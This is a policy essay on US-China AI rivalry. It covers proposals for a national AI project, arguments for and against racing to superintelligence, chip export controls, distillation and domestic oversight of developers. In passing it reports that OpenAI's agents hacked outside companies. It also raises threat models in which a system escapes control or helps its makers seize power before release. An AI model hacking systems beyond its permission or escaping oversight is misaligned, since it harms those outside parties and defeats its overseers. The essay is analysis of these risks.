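The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission proposed a different arrangement, in which the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first. The proposal does not mention a state laboratory, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel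 pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out that the commission offered no specific funding plan. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

The proposal suited the mood in Washington. Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI. But the administration's main policy, the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025, did not make superintelligence its stated goal. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and reap the benefits. That is a contest for markets and general technological leadership. Katzke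 and Futerman had written half a year earlier that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows how the administration meant to speed up its companies:

- Federal agencies should find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and limit AI funding to states whose own rules might make the money less effective.
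- Data centres should escape detailed environmental review where they normally have no significant effect, and agencies should find federal land for them and their power plants.
- The country should keep existing power stations from closing too early and connect new ones faster.
- The Defense Department should sign agreements that guarantee it computing capacity in a national emergency.

The plan also covers research, led by the Pentagon's research agency, into why AI systems behave as they do and how to control them. It includes collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects as well. Its goals are nonbinding, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The executive orders that came with it have more force. One from the same day, listed on the government's *AI Action Plan* website, speeds up federal permits for data centres.

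The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years by connecting AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *US Launches Genesis Mission* (2026) that the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects on 22 July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The White House put federal commitments to the mission at more than $5 billion.

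Genesis pays for work on nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, but it does not pay OpenAI or Anthropic to train a stronger model. Several leading developers have themselves committed $2.4 billion worth of compute to the mission, according to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Better chips or cheaper power could eventually help these companies, but this is an indirect route to superintelligence.

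In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign interference and misuse. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*). This suggests the government does not plan to nationalise the companies. Democrats had won both houses of Congress that week, so a programme like the one the commission wanted, with several years of funding from Congress, would now need their votes.

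### What China funds

China has had a national AI policy for longer. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In May 2024 the state created the third phase of its national chip fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on use, with targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

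The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes the same policy more critically, as massive subsidies meant to make China self-sufficient and globally dominant in key industries, including AI, chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, a visitor's account from late 2025, describes companies that put AI and robots into factories and consumer products before the technology is perfect and adjust them as they go. The government gives them room to do this.

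None of this amounts to a Chinese Manhattan Project, but China's chip programme could speed up superintelligence whether or not anyone in Beijing intends it to. A factory that makes advanced chips for robots and phones can also make chips for training frontier models.

### The case for racing

The most influential argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the argument's four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or will race.

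If a rival built superintelligence first, the defeat could be permanent. Countries have recovered from lost wars because the victor grew weak or divided, or because its own people turned against it. A government with superintelligence could watch everyone, persuade most people and coerce the rest, so Aschenbrenner feared totalitarian rule that might never end. A democracy that had waited to see whether the danger was real would then be unable to recover.

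The argument is compatible with concern for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it during an intelligence explosion and put extra work into making its systems safe. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can stop to investigate a worrying test result, while one only a week ahead can't. The model of Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, since a state with a clear lead has the most reason to pause. A lead would also give Washington bargaining power, which Aschenbrenner hoped it would use to bring other countries into an international safety regime.

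Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give three more arguments that racers could make. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. Safety research may also depend on progress in frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher that would help align stronger systems. Finally, if an intelligence explosion is coming, the decisive advantage may come sooner than it seems.

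Dario Amodei made a related case in October 2024, when he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026 he was calling for slower gains in capability, according to Townhall. This change of emphasis carries some weight because he worked closely with the technology and stood to profit from faster progress, though it doesn't refute his earlier argument.

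### Three barriers to winning

The dangers that Katzke and Futerman derive from the racers' own assumptions are also three barriers that a state must overcome in turn to win the race.

The first danger is war with a rival that attacks the project before it succeeds. A state could escape this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that governments do understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If rivals have a real chance of winning, racing does not assure victory.

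Another risk is losing control of the AI, which Katzke and Futerman link to the speed of progress. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems and stay roughly level, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A country could gain one only if capabilities improved suddenly, which is also when people would have the least time to notice that something was wrong.

A state that got past both barriers would still face concentration of power at home, and might lose its own democracy even if it defeated a foreign autocracy. A race makes that concentration worse because it favours quick, secret decisions.

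Because a state must pass the barriers one after another, moderate chances of failure at each add up to a large one. If a state had an 80% chance of passing each barrier (an invented figure), it would pass all three about 51% of the time. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument can't show that racing is more dangerous than losing. A supporter of racing could accept that all three barriers exist and still prefer those odds to certain subjection. The possibility of joint restraint weakens that reply.

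*Against racing to AGI* lists two other dangers, even if a careful winner kept control of its first system. Rapid disruption of one institution after another could leave a society unable to recover, and people could gradually lose control even to obedient AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions from a sudden takeover, so doubts about one are little reason to dismiss the others. Some could also arise long after the first AGI, so using a lead to make that system safe would not address them.

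### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner more directly. They argue that his plan works only if the winning government wants a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The record is a little more mixed, because the Action Plan calls for research into control and robustness. But that research is one item in a long document about speeding up AI development.

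Companies have also found it hard to keep promises of this kind. OpenAI, then the best-known AI company in the world, pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites reports that it never kept the pledge. A leader has the option of being careful, but may find it hard to use that option after years of fearing the company behind it.

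Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the bargaining would go as planned. They think it would be hard for Washington to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, so even people who mainly fear permanent tyranny have reason to worry about who would hold power in Washington.

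Both sides take superintelligence seriously, think a rival's monopoly would be terrible, and accept that a badly built system could escape control. The critics also grant, for the sake of argument, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question whether winning would allow a state to dominate everyone. The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if the United States didn't race. Aschenbrenner expected China to race whatever the United States did, while his critics think American policy could influence whether China races.

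### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe it, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in it because fear of China helps them argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats to get the policies they wanted. They also point out that neither the US nor China yet has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

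People who think China is racing can cite its companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a beginning and that artificial superintelligence was the goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's aim is AGI. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice.

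These statements show what two important companies want, but they are weaker evidence about the state, which has its own plans and can overrule its companies. American executives said much the same for years before Washington took any interest. The Chinese state's published targets concern the use of AI. The Atlantic Council account likewise describes American companies as fretting about who would reach AGI first while China was "doubling down on deployment", though this is one delegation's impression from a week of meetings and tours a year ago.

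The best evidence against a Chinese state race may be that leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. A government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its companies give the technology away. But it could change its mind, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. American behaviour is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is odd for a state that believes it is in a race for survival.

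On balance, the evidence suggests that China's government was not racing to superintelligence in 2025 and early 2026. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

### How long a lead would last

How much the American lead of six to eight months matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI systems made research ten times faster, seven months would contain almost six years of progress at the old pace. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about a gap that would mean little in most industries. But the lead seems small to anyone who hopes to use it for safety work, because a seven-month halt would erase it unless the rival also slowed down.

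Theft could end a country's lead however fast AI develops. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A spy who copies the leading model's weights gives a rival a system that took months and a fortune to train, though the rival would still need the chips to run it at scale and the people to improve it. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It was among the most closely guarded projects of its time, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949 and ended a four-year American monopoly.

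Building AGI first might also matter less than what comes after it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, compares the development of AGI to a sprint and its use across the economy to a marathon that starts when the sprint ends. During the marathon, countries benefit from AI but also suffer from the accidents, misuse and disruption it causes. Jackson thinks accidents will be unavoidable in systems this complex, so a country that copes well with them could overtake one that built AGI first.

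Suppose, using invented numbers, that the country that wins the sprint gains 10 units a year from AGI and loses 6 to accidents. A second country gets AGI two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 3. The winner nets 4 units a year and the second country nets 7, so the second country's total passes the winner's less than five years after the winner got AGI.

Jackson's argument applies to futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which a country that loses the race to build superintelligence first can still compete over the long term. It doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which the winner uses its first months of superintelligence to make sure that nobody else can compete. If Fearon is right that a nuclear deterrent would survive, that worst case is unlikely for China or the United States, and the ability to sustain a long competition matters more.

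### One national project or several companies

A government that decides to race to build superintelligence must also decide whether to merge its developers into one project. A single project would follow the wartime analogy, but the United States has left several companies to compete. The choice affects secrecy, how carefully developers work and how concentrated power becomes, and no arrangement is best for all three.

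A single project should be easier to guard because it has fewer buildings and fewer staff with access to the weights, and the state can vet all of those staff. The Action Plan already calls for technical standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, though only for military and intelligence use. If several companies are building superintelligence, a spy can choose the one with the weakest defences. But a single project collects every secret in one place, so one well-placed insider could take everything.

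Secrecy keeps information from citizens as well as from rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make it harder to debate the dangers publicly and for the two countries to work together on safety. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", as Townhall recounts. In a classified project, people with security clearances could have gone to prison for saying what they knew.

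In theory, there is a fairly strong argument that merging companies would make them more careful, because companies that no longer fear one another have less reason to cut corners. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster was much lower with two fully hostile teams than with five. If four American companies with one Chinese competitor merged, five teams would become two. However, the model treats all teams as equally hostile, and two governments may hate losing to each other much more than two companies in San Francisco do. A merger could therefore end the milder rivalry between companies but intensify the one between governments.

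Separate companies can also catch one another's mistakes. If one developer finds a dangerous flaw in a common training method, the others can test their own systems for it, and a regulator can compare their answers. A single project has only its own judgement to rely on. But having several companies also makes it more likely that one of them will take a risk the others would reject. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, applies to companies as well as to governments. A merger solves it within one country if the person in charge is cautious, but if that person is reckless, nobody else in the country is in a position to build more carefully.

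The clearest objection to a national project is that it concentrates power. A government that owns the only superintelligence project would have to supervise itself, and its leader would control a system that could make the rest of the state unnecessary. Leaving the work to companies doesn't guarantee a better result. One company could pull ahead of the others in an intelligence explosion, which would give its unelected chief executive the same power with fewer constitutional limits.

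The commission's 2024 proposal lies in between. Several companies would keep competing, with long state contracts and priority access to scarce supplies. Keeping more than one organisation at the frontier would help protect against a takeover of the state. But the proposal seems worse for careful development, because the companies would still be racing one another, with the government now urging them on.

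## Denying rivals chips and models

A country that speeds up its own developers extends its lead only if its rivals speed up less. The United States has therefore also tried to slow China down, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send specified goods or technology abroad. It began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since, most recently in November 2026.

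### The narrow points of the chip supply chain

Very few companies can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia and other American companies design most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

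China has capable chip designers, but manufacturing the most advanced chips requires factories with foreign machines. Washington therefore restricts several stages of the supply chain at once. The October 2022 rules covered chipmaking and supercomputers in China and barred Americans anywhere from supporting Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains. In December 2024 the Biden administration added controls on high-bandwidth memory. That package aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

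Denying China the best chips limits the models its companies can train now, while denying it the best chipmaking machines limits the chips it can make for itself years later.

### How a licence rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items by their technical performance. The exporter of a listed item must check where it is going, who is buying it, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to BIS. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse them under "case-by-case review".

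The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832.

American export controls also cover some goods made abroad. They generally apply to a foreign product if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% if it is going to a sanctioned destination, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. They also apply to certain products made with American technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need permission from the US government to ship a chip to Malaysia.

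The United States still needs help from its allies. It can't search a foreign warehouse without the host country's permission, and its rules make exceptions for companies from some allied countries. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 after American lobbying. Without those controls, Chinese factories could have looked for substitutes that American law did not cover.

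### How fewer chips become a longer lead

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or train them more slowly. It also can't test as many ideas or serve as many customers, which leaves it less money for the next model. If AI systems take over AI research, the number of chips a country has will also determine how many of them it can run, so a shortage would hurt it more than it does today.

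A compute shortage of a given size delays a rival less when progress is fast, though more may happen during the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the compute behind the best models quadruples every year and a rival always has a tenth as much as the leader. The rival then reaches the leader's present level of compute in about 20 months. If its engineers learn to get twice as much out of each chip, and the leader's do not, the delay falls to about 14 months. If compute only doubles every year, the original tenfold shortage delays the rival by about 40 months.

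New controls take time to have an effect because the chips a rival already owns keep working. The rival's disadvantage grows as the leader installs newer chips that the rival cannot buy.

### The H200 exception

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from the United States to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

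The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not face delays, and production for China must not take factory capacity from equally good or better chips for the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, so that prohibited parties do not gain remote access.
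- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

Because of the testing, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. The government can therefore earn money from sales it used to forbid.

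The cap could allow a great deal of compute into China. If American customers bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, with the combined processing performance of about 220,000 B200s. Actual sales depend on the licences officials grant, and The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the shipments as limited.

Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. They may be right, but a developer can train a frontier model on the chips in the meantime. The policy was also uneven. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need a licence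 wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. From October 2023, BIS required a licence to export chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips afterwards plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were all regularly named among the ten largest importers.

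On 16 November 2026 the government issued a rule against this trade, which took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" to get around existing restrictions.

The rule addresses three ways in which a Chinese company could obtain compute, but it leaves gaps in each.

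| Route | New restriction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in a foreign data centre | Suppliers need a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Renting less than that, or renting inside the United States |
| Diverting chips through another country | Exporters need a licence for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States | Diversion through countries without a licence requirement |
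| Having Chinese-designed chips made abroad | Foreign factories have fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled | Making the chips in China |

According to the National Law Review article, 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, would exceed the 12 million limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It also covers companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Licence applications are reviewed case by case, so approval is possible.

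Chip suppliers must now obtain information about how a data centre screens its users, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to serve restricted companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January.

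The exception for American companies gives them an advantage in the five named countries. An American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for the chips, as long as the exporter files reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to foreign data centres regardless of who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

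BIS claims its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable", so companies that thought they were complying may now have to defend what they did.

### Protecting the models

A rival that obtains a leading model doesn't need the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies, restricting who can access them and limiting how much data can leave its network. These measures slow the developer down, because researchers need the weights for their work and a popular model has to run in many data centres.

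An export licence requirement can restrict lawful transfers, such as a company installing its best model abroad, but it does little against theft, because thieves do not apply for licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration used BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to introduce such a requirement for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights, although the United States has tightened its rules on the chips that run models.

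A developer can distill a stronger model by sending it a very large number of questions and training on the answers, without breaking into anything. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its own in February 2026. Both companies have a commercial interest in making these accusations, but they are also the ones who can see the traffic. They can close suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they still have to answer paying customers, and a distiller can pose as many customers at once.

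Distillation helps a follower more than it helps a would-be leader. A developer can use it to approach an existing model's abilities cheaply, but not to get answers that no model can yet give. It is therefore stronger evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models will stay small than that China would overtake an American programme that paused.

A government or a developer can also cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. Cutting off access can work much faster than a chip control, because nobody has to wait for old hardware to become obsolete. But a cutoff by nationality also affects citizens of allied countries, whose governments' cooperation the United States needs for its chip controls. Cutting off access also can't take back answers that a distiller has already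 collected, and it has no effect on a model whose weights are public.

### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers have complained about the lack of chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies' shift to renting chips in Southeast Asia also suggests that the controls had some effect, since the companies would have had less reason to rent so much abroad if they could buy freely at home.

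Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be about 120,000 chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. If a company keeps its chips outside China but rents them to Chinese customers, those customers get the compute despite the export controls, and a search for smuggled chips will find nothing.

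Estimates of smuggling are rough. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The figures cover different years and chips of different quality, and both are old. Still, they suggest that smuggling mattered about as much to China's chip supply as the output of its leading AI chipmaker, so better enforcement could have reduced that supply considerably.

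The effect on the models is harder to measure. The best Chinese models were still about six to eight months behind in 2026, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been with free access to chips. American developers also had more money and a head start. A small gap could mean that the controls failed, or that they held back developers who would otherwise have caught up. In the invented example above, where compute quadruples every year, a developer seven months behind has a little under half of the leader's effective compute. Chinese developers could reach that level with far fewer chips if they made up the difference through efficiency and distillation.

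### Ways around the controls

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, showed how much efficient training can reduce the need for chips. The company reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to the first American rules. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it understates the computing needed to develop the model. Under the November rule, a company could still supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months with 757 H100-class chips, just under the limit for one data centre.

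That would not produce a frontier model in 2026, and a large training run is hard to split across many unconnected sites. A finished model is easier to spread out, because separate data centres can answer separate users. So the limit is likely to hinder training new models more than using existing ones.

Chinese companies also knew the rule was coming. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that they were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before it arrived. Those contracts now need licences if they exceed the limit. But a data centre outside the United States may be slow to comply, and investigators have to find out that it is serving Chinese users.

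There is also an exemption for systems that recommend products, services or content, such as those behind a social media feed. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, and operators have to file reports. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so officials have to check what the software is doing as well as where the hardware is.

Selling foreign customers computing time inside the United States is a different kind of gap, because the rule does not treat it as an export. Cloud companies have understood for nearly twenty years that selling computing power is not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. A foreign customer using chips in an American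 data centre is at least easier to cut off, because the chips remain under American law.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with any policy of denial. If an American developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers get them too, without theft or distillation. A Brazilian or Thai company can also download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips for its own customers. The company would not appear to be providing compute to a Chinese company, but it would be spreading Chinese technology.

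The US government is pressing other governments to help close these gaps, since it needs foreign officials to find out whether anyone obeys its rules. When it reviews a licence application, it will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. It may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Investigators could compare these figures with a seller's records, but only if Malaysia collects them accurately and shares them.

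### China's countermeasures

China also controls chokepoints in the supply chain. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, one day after the American controls on memory.

In 2025 China used rare earths to make Washington retreat. In September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half-owned by them. China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its mineral ban and much of its new rare-earth regime. Washington could introduce the ownership rule without Beijing's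 consent, but it was not willing to keep the rule in the face of China's export controls.

The November 2026 chip rule strained this truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November with the suspension of the mineral ban due to expire later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes unusual warmth between them but no breakthrough on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls because doing so would wreck the truce, which comes up for extension on 10 January 2027.

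Mineral controls have much the same weakness as chip controls. Each time China cuts off supplies, other countries have more reason to open mines and refineries, though these take years to build. China can therefore hurt American industry more in the near term than over a decade. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the near-term harm may matter most.

### Time for safety or a reason to race

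Supporters of controls can defend them on safety grounds, without appealing to national dominance. If fewer projects are close to the frontier, fewer can make a fatal mistake, and the leader has more time to be careful. Denying chips also seems less dangerous than attacking a data centre. Unlike a law that slows domestic developers, it does not require a government to give up any of its own progress.

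But the extra time helps only if someone spends it on safety. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). He did not mention using the lead to slow down. BIS likewise justified the rule on national security grounds and promised to promote the use of American technology worldwide. The United States has controlled chips while trying to speed up its own companies, so it is using the extra time to extend its lead.

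Critics argue that controls make a race more likely. A Chinese official who reads that an American rule is meant to impair China's chip industry could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to keep China weak. China would then have more reason to fund its own chips and treat AI as a contest for survival. An independent Chinese supply chain would reduce American influence over how China uses compute and make chips less useful for verifying a later agreement.

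The record only partly supports the critics. In 2017, five years before the first of these controls, China set a goal of leading in AI, and it was already subsidising its chip industry. The controls probably strengthened that effort, since Chinese buyers who cannot rely on Nvidia have a reason to accept a worse domestic chip. But as far as public evidence shows, four years of restrictions had not led the Chinese state to race towards superintelligence.

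This could change if the controls became much more effective. A government that is six months behind and can rent chips abroad has little reason to panic. If it saw the gap widening and had no lawful way to close it, it might turn to theft or sabotage, or threaten to disrupt the technology to gain a say in decisions about it. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to race unless it greatly fears losing control of AI.

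A credible offer to relax the controls in return for restraint would make this outcome less likely, because China would gain something by slowing down and the United States would be using its lead to improve safety. So far, Washington has mostly traded controls for other things. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) observes that the government has increasingly used them as a general tool of foreign policy. In the 2025 truce, the United States exchanged one control for access to minerals. Chinese leaders who have seen a control removed in a trade deal have little reason to think they must limit their own AI programme to get the next one removed.

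## Restraining developers at home

A government has more control over its own developers than over a rival's chip supply. It can question their staff, inspect their data centres and take them to court without another country's help. Because the leading developers are American, the United States could slow frontier AI development through domestic law alone, while China could slow only developers behind the frontier.

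Restraints on developers range from promises that a company can drop at any time to a ban enforced with prison sentences. Stronger restraints change more of the conditions under which superintelligence would emerge, but to enforce them, officials have to see more of what developers are doing.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | What officials must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Care, if companies keep their word | Nothing, so they may not notice a broken promise |
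| Incident reporting | Care, because one company's failure warns the others | Failures that a company would rather hide |
| Outside audit | Care | Internal records, and whether the controls work |
| Testing before release | Care, and the speed of release | The finished model, before customers get it |
| Licence above a threshold | Care, speed and the number of builders | Who is training large models, and with how much compute |
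| Power to halt training | Speed, and who has the final say | Training while it is under way |
| Prohibition | Who builds, how many build, and how fast | Every project in the country, including secret ones |

It matters whether a rule applies while a company is building a model or only when it releases one. A superintelligent system could escape, or help its makers seize power, before it had any customers, in which case a test just before release would come too late.

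### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the leading American AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. In September the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined. Vague commitments are hard to break, and Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommended fixing those that were underspecified.

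The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about who checks the companies. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an independent auditor assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, but does not mention automated AI research, the most direct route to superintelligence.

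The accord is not a law. It also sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company can choose its own auditor and two companies can pass quite different tests.

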